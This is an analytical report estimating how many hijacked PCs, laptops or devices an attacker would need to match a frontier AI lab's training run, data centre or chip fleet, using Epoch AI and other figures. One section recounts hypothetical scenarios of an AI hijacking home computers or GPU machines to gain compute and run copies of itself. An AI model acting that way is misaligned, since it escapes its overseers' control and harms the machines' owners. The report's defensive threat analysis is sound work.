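# Could one attacker match a frontier AI lab's computing power with hijacked machines?

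## What the question asks and where it came from

Leading AI companies train their models on very large collections of specialised chips, which few others can afford. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by a large group of experts. Criminals have long hijacked other people's computers and run them as networks without paying for them. The question is whether one attacker could hijack enough machines to match a leading lab's computing power.

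The first part of the question is how many hijacked machines would match the computation that a frontier lab, meaning a developer of the most capable models, uses for training. The second is whether getting that many machines would be harder than breaking into the lab and taking the finished model or the software that produced it. Defenders need both answers to decide where to focus. If the number of machines is small, attackers could easily bypass protections on the labs' own data centres. If it is enormous, defenders should put their effort into other measures, above all preventing theft.

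### Measuring computation

Researchers measure the work of training an AI model in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on numbers that can have fractional parts. FLOP is the amount of work, and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) is the speed of a chip or network. Many authors write FLOP/s as FLOPS, which is easy to confuse with FLOP. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a study of computing as an instrument of national power, likens the amount to a stock and the speed to a flow. A machine that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s completes 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in a day (86,400 seconds).

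Google trained PaLM, an older language model, with 2.56 × 10²⁴ FLOP over 64 days, according to AI Impacts' *How much computing capacity exists in GPUs and TPUs in Q1 2023?* (2023). That is an average speed of about 4.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. A network half as fast could have done the same work in 128 days. So a target in FLOP can be converted into a number of machines only once the attacker's time limit is set.

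The H100, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia, is the common unit for comparing AI hardware. The research group Epoch AI converts other AI chips into H100-equivalents by comparing their rated speeds with 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format that suits much AI work. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* counts one H100 as 1,979 trillion FLOP/s, which makes PaLM's average speed equal to about 230 H100s. Matching that speed in practice would take more chips, because a chip never sustains its rated speed during training. Engineers call the share of rated speed that goes to useful training work the chip's utilisation.

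The H100 is a graphics processor, or GPU. An ordinary processor has a modest number of powerful cores, which suit instructions that must follow one another, while a GPU has thousands of simpler units that work side by side. Engineers designed GPUs to draw images, but they also suit AI. A modern model passes data through many layers, and each layer requires a huge number of multiplications that a GPU can do in parallel because they do not depend on one another. A hijacked computer with a good graphics card may therefore be far more useful to an attacker than one without.

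### What an attacker would be after

Training is the long computation that produces a model. Software repeatedly runs the model on examples and adjusts the strengths of the connections between its nodes to reduce its mistakes. The first stage, which needs the most computing power, takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Inference is the computation the finished model does to answer a question.

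Scattered machines are better suited to running a finished model than to training one. If each machine can hold a copy of the finished model, a thousand machines can answer a thousand questions without exchanging data with one another. In training, all the machines work on the same model. Each one processes different examples and calculates slightly different adjustments, which the machines must then combine to keep their copies of the model from diverging.

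A model's weights are the connection strengths that training produces. RAND, an American research organisation, uses the term for everything a model learns in training, and calls the weights the "crown jewels" of a developer's work because they are the product of its spending on data, methods and computation. Whoever copies them can skip the training run, although running a large model still takes serious hardware. The code is the instructions that people wrote to train and run the model, and it contains none of the learned numbers. Stealing only the code would make a hijacker's task easier by teaching them more about how to train a model, but they would still have to find the computing power to do it.

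A botnet is a network of hijacked machines that one operator commands remotely. MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues attackers' techniques, lists mass phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up passwords) and denial-of-service attacks (floods of traffic that knock a website offline) as typical uses. Both need many machines and internet connections but little computation. Several of the operations in MITRE's catalogue used home and small-office routers, which relay traffic well but are nearly useless for training AI models. Because operators have built botnets for their connections, the reported number of machines can mislead anyone who treats it as a measure of computing power.

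### From stolen hardware to AI minds

The idea of an intruder using stolen hardware is older than today's language models, and in its early form the intruder was usually an AI. In 2012, participants in an online discussion of AI risk argued over how a newly built AI might gather computing power. One suggested that it could spread through video games, which would give it access to the graphics processors of home PCs and an innocent reason for using them. A sceptic replied that it could simply infect Windows PCs and run a botnet, as criminals already did, but that any such plan would face diminishing returns from splitting one computation among many machines. Past some point, the machines would spend more time synchronising than working. Bandwidth (how much data a connection carries per second) and latency (how long data takes to arrive) would limit them further, which the sceptic said was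 why companies like Google spent so much on custom data centres.

The video-game scenario's author accepted much of this, agreeing that botnets add up to little computing power and that home PCs would only be a start until the AI could pay for its own data centres. But each AI in the scenario would fit on a single gaming PC, so the scenario did not depend on one giant computation. Millions of copies would cooperate as people in an organisation do, over links far faster than speech.

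That answer is reasonable for an existing AI trying to run more copies of itself. It doesn't help someone who has no model yet and wants to train one, because the copies in a training run must keep their weights synchronised. The sceptic's point about bandwidth and latency therefore applies almost in full to a human hijacker.

The scenario's author guessed that a cluster of perhaps 10 to 100 high-end GPUs of the time could run such an AI, but neither side estimated the world's total stock of hardware. Grace (2016), in *What if you turned the world's hardware into AI minds?*, took an estimate of the combined speed of all the world's computers and divided it by the speed of a human brain. The result is the number of human-like minds the hardware could run if AI used hardware as efficiently as the brain does.

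The numerator came from AI Impacts' *Global computing capacity*, which based its estimate on hardware spending. The world spent very roughly $300 billion to $1,500 billion on computing hardware in 2015, the cheapest hardware cost about $3 per billion FLOP/s, and machines lasted about three years. Together, these figures give a total capacity of 3 × 10²⁰ to 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. After some downward corrections, AI Impacts settled on a lower bound of 2 × 10²⁰, because the world already had about that much in 2007, according to an earlier inventory. The page now carries a warning that it is out of date and may have been wrong even for 2015.

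The bottom of the fraction, the brain's speed, was far more uncertain, with published estimates running from 3 × 10¹³ to 10²⁵ FLOP/s and a median of 10¹⁸. At the median, all the world's hardware equalled between a few hundred and about 1,500 extra minds. Grace compared this to the workforce of a project that spends a few hundred million dollars a year on wages, such as Facebook. Even the most generous combination of estimates gave about 50 million minds, or roughly 1% of the world's population.

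Both parts of the fraction have since changed. Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain at its tasks. That is a thousandth of Grace's median, so the same hardware could run a thousand times as many minds. The amount of hardware has also grown. AI Impacts estimated that the world's GPUs and Google's comparable chips totalled about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP/s in early 2023. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold AI chips equal to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, or about 4 × 10²² FLOP/s at their rated speed.

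| Hardware | Speed (FLOP/s) | Minds, if a brain is 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | Minds, if a brain is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| All computers, end of 2015 (AI Impacts) | 2 × 10²⁰ to 1.5 × 10²¹ | 200 to 1,500 | 200,000 to 1.5 million |
| GPUs and Google's AI chips, early 2023 (AI Impacts) | 4 × 10²¹ | 4,000 | 4 million |
| AI chips sold by end of 2025 (Epoch AI) | 4 × 10²² | 40,000 | 40 million |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because they cover different kinds of machine and because part of the rise from 2023 to 2025 comes from counting less precise 8-bit arithmetic. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) uses the electricity that data centres consume to estimate AI-grade computing in 2024 at 1.8 × 10²¹ to 1.1 × 10²² FLOP/s, which is broadly similar to the figures in the table. At Sharma's central figure of 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for a brain, that equals 180,000 to 1.1 million brain-equivalents,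 which he offers as an upper limit on physical capacity, not a count of minds.

Grace's method can be applied to the hijacker by changing both halves of the fraction. The numerator becomes the hardware the attacker captures, which will be a small part of the world's total, and the denominator becomes the computation used in a training run instead of the brain's. The new denominator is much less uncertain, because developers sometimes publish how much computation a run took and outsiders can often estimate it when they don't. The figure for the brain is uncertain by twelve orders of magnitude.

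A later forum question raised the training problem itself. Its author had noticed the power of Folding@home, a project that runs scientific simulations on volunteers' computers, and wondered whether a similar network could train a very large model. A friend doubted that single GPUs would work and suggested clusters instead, each with enough GPUs to hold the whole model. The author asked how much more it would cost to train the model that way.

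The replies were mostly discouraging. One respondent listed three obstacles: training needs fast and dense connections, it works poorly when machines come and go, and a malicious participant could corrupt the model by sending subtly false results. Another considered a hypothetical brain-sized model and estimated that, even after heavy compression, the clusters would have to exchange about a terabyte at every step. One such transfer would take about 22 hours over a home connection of 100 megabits per second. A more hopeful respondent pointed to two small models that volunteers had trained over the public internet, at roughly three times the cost of a well-connected cluster, and was unsure whether very large models would fare much worse.

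Some of this is out of date. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes newer algorithms that may allow large-scale training over slower connections, and reports that the number of startups trying this has risen rapidly since about the beginning of 2024.

### One person, and a training run

Most earlier versions of the question had a different attacker or a different aim. Grace had in mind a superintelligence that takes over the world's hardware to run its own software. In one of the stories in *GPT-2030 and Catastrophic Drives*, an AI breaks into machines with GPUs to run more copies of itself. Current research does cover training scattered across many sites, but it assumes a rich and organised developer. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) considers a company that hides from regulators by spreading a training run over many small sites, each with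 up to 16 H100-equivalents, connected by ordinary consumer internet. Those conditions would severely handicap a company, but they are still much better than what an attacker would have with hijacked household PCs.

In the forum discussion, the questioner's friend guessed that a developer trying to escape detection might accept 1.5 times the normal cost, but that nobody would bother at five times. A fivefold cost would not by itself deter a hijacker, who doesn't pay for the hardware. But the hijacker would have to find five times as many machines and keep control of them for the length of the run, while owners switch them off, notice that they have become slow, or have the malware removed.

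The question also assumes that the attacker is alone. A lab needs data and specialised labour as well as computing power to train a model, and a botnet supplies only the computing power. AI has made criminals less dependent on specialised labour. Trend Micro, a security company, describes a botnet operation in which AI did work that used to require a hired specialist. But running a large training job on unreliable machines takes other skills, so an attacker whose botnet matched a lab's hardware might still not be able to train a model as good as the lab's.

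The count comes down to one formula:

N = (C × D) ÷ (s × u × a × t)

Here N is the number of machines and C is the training compute of the target model, in FLOP. D is the distribution loss, the factor by which compute must grow because training is spread over many separate copies of the model. In the denominator, s is the peak speed of one machine in FLOP/s, u is its utilisation, a is its availability (the share of the day it is switched on, connected and free to use), and t is the length of the run in seconds.

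This report first sets the target, C, based on what frontier labs now spend on training. It then uses typical figures for a hijacked PC to convert C into a first count of machines, before allowing for D. Losses from training over the ordinary internet raise that count and may rule out some machines altogether. The report checks the estimate against real botnets, comparing how many machines their operators held and how long they kept them. It then covers other routes to the same capability: stealing weights or code, downloading a model whose weights are public, training a model on a stronger one's answers, and using stolen accounts.

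## How much compute a frontier lab uses

"Frontier-scale" computing can mean one training run, one large data centre or all the chips a lab uses. The largest training run with a public estimate would have kept about 100,000 H100s busy for six months. The largest data centre holds the equivalent of about 1.5 million H100s, and the largest lab's whole fleet was equivalent to about 1.7 million at the end of 2025. An attacker who wants a single model has to match only the training run, so the value of C in the formula comes from that run.

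### One training run

In mid-2026, Epoch AI listed the training run for Grok 4, from xAI (now SpaceXAI), as the largest known, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has since overtaken it, at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP according to Our World in Data, which republishes Epoch AI's estimates. *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l’intelligenza artificiale* (Bhatia, 2026) gives 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, so Astra's training took about 45 times as much compute.

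Outsiders have to estimate most of these figures. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* explains how Epoch AI makes its estimates. When a developer reveals a model's size and the amount of training data, Epoch AI counts the operations directly. When it knows only the hardware, it multiplies the number of chips by their speed and the length of the run. For example, a run on 30,000 H100s for 45 days would come to about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP if the chips did useful work at 30% of their rated 8-bit speed. The 30% is a guess, which is why Epoch AI prefers to count operations. When it can use neither method, it estimates compute from the training cost or the model's test scores.

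Epoch AI grades each estimate by confidence, and even those with the best grade could be off by a factor of three in either direction. At that grade, Astra's true figure could be anywhere from 3 × 10²⁶ to 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Estimates with the worst grade could be off by a factor of 31. About half of the notable models in the database have no figure at all, including many of the newest leading ones, so a lab may already have finished a larger run without anyone outside knowing.

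Some frontier models took much less compute. In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and often far less (凤凰网, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that this limit covers the later stages of training as well as the first. But Vladimir Nesov, a commenter there, noted that Anthropic's strongest models may have taken more, since McCandlish said only "most", and used 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP as a working figure for one of them, Claude Fable 5.0.

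A reasonable range for C is therefore 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP. The bottom of the range applies to an attacker who can train as efficiently as Anthropic. An attacker without Anthropic's methods would probably get a weaker model from the same amount of computation.

### How long a run lasts

Training time for frontier models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year, according to Epoch AI's study of 38 large language models released since 2020, each among the five largest by compute at release. Epoch AI expects training runs to stop getting longer at around nine months, because longer runs would waste effort.

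The reason is that chips and training methods keep improving. Suppose a developer has to finish by a fixed date and can't change its chips or methods after starting. A run of T years gets T years of computing, but its technology is T years old by the end. If technology improves at a continuous rate g, the useful result is proportional to T × e^(−gT), which is greatest when T = 1/g. Epoch AI's central estimates are that each year, better algorithms multiply the value of a given amount of compute by 3 and better hardware multiplies the amount of compute a dollar buys by 1.35. That makes g = ln(3 × 1.35), or about 1.4, and the best length about 8.6 months. Epoch AI's uncertainty range for the best length is 6.1 to 14.2 months.

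A hijacker who keeps adding newly captured machines isn't limited to the hardware they started with, so hardware can be left out of the calculation. That raises the best length for a training run to about 11 months.

Epoch AI's trend in the length of training runs reaches the 8.6-month limit in about May 2027, which implies runs of roughly seven months in autumn 2026. OpenAI hasn't said how long it took to train Astra. If it took a round 180 days, or 1.56 × 10⁷ seconds, Astra's 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP would mean an average speed of 6.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

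About 31,000 H100s could deliver that if they always ran at their full rated 8-bit speed, but real training falls well short of it. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume utilisation of 15% to 35% for the first stage of training on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower memory and slower links between chips. They assume less for reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model practises tasks and learns from its scores. At 30% utilisation, Astra's run would need about 102,000 H100s for 180 days.

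If OpenAI trained Astra in 16-bit arithmetic at the same utilisation, it would have needed about 204,000 H100s, because an H100's rated speed is half as high with 16-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones. Epoch AI counts a multiplication as the same amount of work at either precision.

### One data centre

The largest AI data centre is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which SpaceXAI owns. In late November 2026, Epoch AI estimated its capacity at 1.475 million H100-equivalents, with 1,246 megawatts of power for the computing equipment. The second largest is OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, with 1.019 million H100-equivalents, and the fifth largest has 769,000.

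The estimate for Colossus 2 rests on unusually good evidence, because the site's owner disclosed chip counts in a stock-market filing. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* reports that the site grew from 110,000 Nvidia processors in October 2025 to about 440,000 in June 2026. Each is equivalent to roughly 2.5 H100s, so the June total is equivalent to 1.1 million H100s, at an estimated cost of $35.8 billion. Satellite pictures of the cooling equipment and estimates of the power supply support those numbers. The site has grown by about a third since June 2026.

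Most owners disclose less, so Epoch AI often has to infer their sites' power from the cooling equipment visible from above, then work out how many chips that power could run. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* reports that about 80% of its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The rankings also change quickly. In early November, that list still had Amazon's New Carlisle site, which serves Anthropic, ahead of Colossus 2 on power.

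A data centre's capacity is a poor guide to the compute used in one training run. A site can run many jobs at once, and SpaceXAI shares Colossus 2 with Anthropic and with Cursor, a company that makes programming tools. AI data centres also draw only 60% to 80% of their power capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance. However, the capacity of the largest site does limit how much compute a developer could put into one run without linking distant buildings. At 30% utilisation, Colossus 2 could do about 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 180 days, about 14 times Astra's total.

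### A lab's whole fleet

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing capacity five leading labs had at the end of 2025. The figures cover research, training and inference, and include rented chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use.

| Lab | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 |
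| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 |

OpenAI probably used the most compute, but its range overlaps heavily with Google DeepMind's. The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because their parent companies own far more chips than the labs use, and outsiders can't see how the companies divide them. SpaceXAI's range is narrow because most of its chips were in two well-documented data centres.

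These fleets have grown since. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with a reported $6.8 billion on cloud computing in all of 2025.

OpenAI is the only one of the five to have disclosed its total capacity over time, and it did so in units of electrical power. Epoch AI converts the power into chips in five steps:

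1. It starts with OpenAI's own figures: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025.
2. It adjusts the last figure for rounding, for possible errors in OpenAI's own total, and for the chance that OpenAI included the power for cooling and other building systems. The central result is 1,950 megawatts for computing equipment.
3. It works out which chips the power went to. OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips on long contracts, so Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year match what Nvidia was selling about three months earlier. If Nvidia had sold equal numbers of a 1,500-watt chip and a 1,000-watt chip, 60% of the new power would go to the first type and 40% to the second.
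4. It divides the power for each type of chip by what one chip needs, including its share of the server and other computing equipment. An H100 needs about 1,450 watts. A GB200, a newer Nvidia chip, needs about 2,090 watts but does the work of 2.53 H100s.
5. It converts every type into H100-equivalents and adds them up, which gives 1.74 million.

A simpler calculation gives a rough check on this result. With about three H100-generation chips for every two newer ones, a megawatt supports about 945 H100-equivalents, so 1,950 megawatts would support 1.84 million. The full calculation gives a lower number partly because it includes older, less efficient chips.

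The largest single risk to the estimate is that OpenAI's "1.9 gigawatts" includes cooling, which would lower the estimate to just over 1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI thinks there is a 90% chance that OpenAI meant computing equipment alone. The estimate also depends on the chip mix. It would be too low if OpenAI received more of the newest chips than Nvidia's average customer, or too high if slow installation left it with older chips.

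The total probably also leaves out the chips that Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers. Epoch AI thinks these might add about 25% to it. They matter little to how much compute an attacker would have to match, because OpenAI can't switch them to training.

OpenAI's compute can also be estimated from its spending. The company reportedly paid $16.3 billion for cloud computing in 2025. Assuming plausible rental prices, Epoch AI converts that into 1.64 million H100-equivalents at the end of the year, very close to the estimate based on power. The two methods agree less well for 2024, when the estimate was 506,000 from spending and 384,000 from power. The estimate for the end of 2025 is probably right to within about a third.

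The evidence on Anthropic is weaker because it comes mainly from a memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. That would be about three quarters of OpenAI's power, yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud computing in 2025. Cheaper chips from Amazon and Google and rapid growth late in the year may each explain part of the gap.

### Why the final run is a small part of the bill

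A lab uses only a small share of its research compute for the final training runs of the models it releases. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, with 9.6% going to those runs. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, artificial training data and models that OpenAI did not release.

Documents that two smaller Chinese companies published before going public show a similar pattern. Final runs took 12.3% of research compute spending at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. MiniMax's share depends heavily on a rough estimate for its Hailuo models and falls to about 12% without them.

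These are shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation, because experiments lose more chip time to failed jobs and idle periods between tests. If OpenAI's experiments used chips half as efficiently as its final runs, the final runs would account for about 17.5% of the FLOP instead of 9.6%.

The fleet estimates are consistent with this. OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and serving users, which leaves about 870,000 H100-equivalents for research at the end of the year. Astra's run would use about 102,000 of them, or 12%. The true share may be lower, since OpenAI was adding chips throughout 2026.

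Labs experiment this much because a large run is expensive and risky. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said on a podcast quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that a lab wants to know its methods work before it commits to a long run. A larger run doesn't guarantee a much better model. Grok 4 was trained on more data than any earlier model, but it did not seem markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. According to Transformer, some observers suspect that it lacked its rivals' improvements in method.

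An attacker who matches only the final run therefore gets the computing power without the lab's knowledge of how to use it. They could make up part of the difference by copying. Denain and Wu argue that companies behind the frontier should need fewer experiments, because they can read published research, study leading models and train on those models' answers. MiniMax's higher share fits that argument but Z.ai's share does not, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

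OpenAI's 10% compares the compute for a year's released models with the compute for a year's research, much of which serves later models, so it does not mean that one model takes ten times the compute of its final run. Someone who follows a published recipe might need only a few small tests. But if an attacker has just enough machines for one run, and the training goes wrong in the fifth month or the finished model turns out to be poor, they have to hold the botnet for another six months and start again. Allowing for one complete failure doubles C, before counting any experiments.

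### The three targets compared

The table gives every target as rated 8-bit speed. The figures for the training runs are based on 180 days at 30% utilisation. Finishing in 90 days or training in 16-bit arithmetic would each double the hardware a run needs. The table shows the data centre and the fleet at full capacity, whatever their owners use them for.

| Target | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Rated 8-bit speed (FLOP/s) | H100-equivalents | Size relative to Astra's run |
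|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run: most Claude models of 2026 | 2026 | under 10²⁶ | under 2.1 × 10¹⁹ | under 11,000 | under 0.11 |
| One run: Grok 4 | largest known in mid-2026 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1.1 × 10²⁰ | 54,000 | 0.53 |
| One run: GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 9.4 × 10²⁶ | 2.0 × 10²⁰ | 102,000 | 1 |
| One data centre: Colossus 2 | late November 2026 | – | 2.9 × 10²¹ | 1,475,000 | 14 |
| One lab's fleet: OpenAI | end of 2025 | – | 3.4 × 10²¹ | 1,743,000 | 17 |

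## How many hijacked machines would match it

Matching one frontier training run would take about 13 million hijacked gaming PCs or about 770 million ordinary laptops. These figures are for a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, completed in 100 days. They leave out the losses from training on scattered machines. Leaked data in Transformer's article suggest that OpenAI took 90 to 100 days to train GPT-4.

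Without the distribution loss D, the earlier formula becomes:

N = C ÷ (t × s × u × a)

For gaming PCs the calculation goes as follows:

1. A hundred days is 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds, so the whole network has to do 5.8 × 10¹⁹ useful FLOP every second.
2. A gaming card has a peak speed of about 5 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. At 30% utilisation it does 1.5 × 10¹³ while it runs.
3. If the attacker can use it for 30% of the day, it averages 4.5 × 10¹² FLOP/s.
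4. Dividing 5.8 × 10¹⁹ by 4.5 × 10¹² gives 12.9 million machines.

An H100 in a data centre can run all day, and its peak speed with 16-bit numbers is 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. At the same 30% utilisation, the run needs about 195,000 of them. The earlier figure of 54,000 H100s for Grok 4 was for 180 days of training with 8-bit arithmetic. One H100 does the work of about 66 hijacked gaming PCs, because it is about 20 times as fast as a gaming card and runs for more than three times as many hours.

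The same counts roughly fit GPT-6 Astra, whose larger run would need almost the same speed if it lasted 180 days.

Epoch AI also estimates that Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, which would keep about 102,500 chips busy for 100 days, only about half of 195,000. For both of Epoch AI's estimates to be right, each chip must have averaged 5.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which is 57% of its 16-bit peak or 29% of its 8-bit peak. Reaching 57% would be unusually high, so xAI may have done much of the work in 8-bit arithmetic. Or one of the estimates may be wrong, since both rest largely on vague public statements from xAI. If xAI did use 8-bit arithmetic, an attacker with fairly new graphics cards could do the same and would need about half as many machines.

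### The speed of a gaming card

The table uses Nvidia's specifications for three generations of the same mid-range gaming card, with the H100 for comparison. The speeds are for dense arithmetic, in which the chip performs every multiplication.

| | RTX 3070 | RTX 4070 | RTX 5070 | H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed (trillion FLOP/s) | 40.6 | 58.3 | 61.7 | 989 |
| 8-bit speed (trillion FLOP/s) | not supported | 116.6 | 123.5 | 1,979 |
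| Memory (gigabytes) | 8 | 12 | 12 | 80 |

The figure of 5 × 10¹³ FLOP/s falls between the speeds of the RTX 3070 and RTX 4070 graphics cards. The best evidence on whether that is typical of gaming PCs is a monthly survey by Valve, which runs the PC game store Steam. The RTX 5070 was the most common card in November 2026, according to TechPowerUp's *Steam Hardware Survey*, but only 3.68% of the machines had one. The older and slower RTX 3060 was close behind at 3.57%. Judd (2026) reports in *Steam Hardware Survey* that Nvidia made 72.3% of the graphics hardware, AMD 19.2% and Intel 8%.

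So 5 × 10¹³ is a fair estimate for a recent mid-range card but probably too high for the average machine on Steam. It is certainly too high for the average PC, because the survey covers only Steam users who choose to take part, and people who play games buy better graphics cards than other people. An attacker who hijacks PCs at random would get many machines with no separate graphics card.

Memory may matter as much as speed. HardverFokusz.hu's *Az RTX 5070 lett a legnépszerűbb videókártya* (2026) reports that 35% of the surveyed machines have 8 gigabytes of graphics memory, 21% have 12, and only 2% have 24. These shares are unreliable because the 8 and 12 gigabyte groups each grew by about eight percentage points in one month, which Judd thinks is a sampling error or a change in how Valve detects memory. But no plausible correction would make a frontier model fit on one card. OpenAI needed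 more than 10 terabytes of memory to train GPT-4, according to Gensyn's *GPT@home*, which is the combined memory of more than 800 cards with 12 gigabytes each.

### Utilisation and availability

Gensyn gives a utilisation of 38% to 43% for Meta's Llama 3.1 and 32% to 36% for GPT-4, and blames much of the loss on hardware failures and network problems. Meta had more than 400 unexpected interruptions while training Llama 3.1, about eight a day. Gensyn promotes decentralised training, but these figures don't help its case, so there is little reason to suspect it of exaggerating them.

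For a hijacked PC, 30% is generous because it assumes that the card rarely waits for data from other machines, even though that data arrives over a home internet connection. A more cautious figure is 15%, the bottom of the range that Denain and Wu use for data-centre training.

Availability is the least reliable number in the calculation because it is an assumption unsupported by measurement. At 30%, the attacker gets 7.2 hours a day from each machine, and the owner can't be playing a game that needs the same graphics card during those hours. A desktop left on overnight could provide more hours, while a laptop opened for an hour in the evening would provide far fewer.

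Running the cards that long would also cost their owners money. An RTX 5070 can draw 250 watts, so 7.2 hours a day for 100 days would add as much as 180 kilowatt-hours to each owner's electricity bill. Across 12.9 million machines, that comes to about 2,300 gigawatt-hours, more than seven times the 310 gigawatt-hours that Epoch AI estimates for training Grok 4, cooling included. The attacker wouldn't pay for the electricity, but some owners would notice the fan noise, the heat or the higher bill.

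### Machines without a graphics card

An ordinary processor is far slower. PC Gamer's *Folding@Home is now equivalent to an exascale supercomputer* equates one exaFLOPS, or 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, with 312,500 of AMD's 64-core desktop processors. That is about 5 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per core, so a laptop with ten such cores would reach 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s. Tom's Hardware's *Folding@Home Network Breaks the ExaFLOP Barrier In Fight Against Coronavirus* puts a high-end desktop PC of 2020 at about 10¹² FLOP/s, and half of that is reasonable for a laptop.

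Assuming 50% utilisation and 30% availability, a laptop averages 7.5 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, so the run would need about 770 million laptops, nearly one for every ten people alive. Many recent laptops also have graphics or AI circuits that are much faster than their processor cores. If those made each laptop ten times as fast, the run would need 77 million laptops, still about six times the number of gaming PCs required.

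Botnets often consist of even weaker devices. A cheap television box might have four cores that each run 1.5 billion cycles a second and do eight floating-point operations per cycle, which gives about 5 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. The speeds for cameras and routers in the next table are order-of-magnitude guesses. The table also assumes that all three kinds of device are available all day, which favours the attacker.

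| Machine | Peak speed (FLOP/s) | Utilisation | Availability | Number needed for the run | H100s that a million of them would match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming PC | 5 × 10¹³ | 30% | 30% | 13 million | 15,000 |
| Laptop, processor only | 5 × 10¹¹ | 50% | 30% | 770 million | 250 |
| Television box | 5 × 10¹⁰ | 50% | 100% | 2.3 billion | 80 |
| Security camera | 5 × 10⁹ | 50% | 100% | 23 billion | 8 |
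| Router | 10⁹ | 50% | 100% | 116 billion | 2 |

Even if the guesses for routers are off by a factor of ten and the attacker needs 12 billion rather than 116 billion, that is still far more than anyone could hijack. Routers also have so little memory that most could not hold a useful piece of a large model, even if they were faster.

In a mixed botnet, nearly all the computing power comes from the machines with good graphics cards. If an attacker controls a million devices, of which 50,000 are gaming PCs and the rest are routers, the gaming PCs supply 99.8% of the useful speed, and the whole botnet matches about 760 H100s.

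### Matching a data centre or a whole fleet

This table shows how many machines it would take to match each of the larger targets at the rates already given, about 66 gaming PCs or 4,000 laptops per H100.

| Target | H100s or equivalents | Gaming PCs | Laptops |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days | 195,000 | 13 million | 770 million |
| Colossus 2, November 2026 | 1,475,000 | 97 million | 5.8 billion |
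| OpenAI's fleet, end of 2025 | 1,743,000 | 115 million | 6.9 billion |

These estimates again assume that Colossus 2 and OpenAI's fleet run at full capacity. If Colossus 2 delivers only 60% to 80% of its computing capacity, in line with the average power use of AI data centres, 58 to 78 million gaming PCs would match it. Based on Epoch AI's uncertainty range for OpenAI's chips, matching the fleet would take 82 to 144 million gaming PCs.

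Half of the fleet serves OpenAI's users, who number around one billion, according to Epoch AI. An attacker who wants one model for their own use would not need that half.

### Folding@home and the world's graphics cards

Folding@home runs on the home computers of volunteers, many of whom joined early in the COVID-19 pandemic to help study the virus. In April 2020 the network passed 2.4 exaFLOPS, more than the 500 fastest supercomputers combined, according to TechSpot's *Folding@home project passes 2.4 ExaFLOPS, more than the top 500 supercomputers combined*. The training run needs 24 times that speed for 100 days without a break.

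Even that comparison probably overstates Folding@home's speed. The project publishes one count of the operations its hardware performs and a second, larger count of those an ordinary "x86" processor would need for the same work. AnandTech reproduced the project's table for 25 March 2020, which lists the Windows machines at 0.68 exaFLOPS by the first count and 1.38 by the second. A user in the forum thread *Over 2 exaflops!* noticed the same twofold difference. The record of 2.4 exaFLOPS appears to use the larger count, so the hardware's own speed was probably nearer 1.2 exaFLOPS, and the run would need 48 times that.

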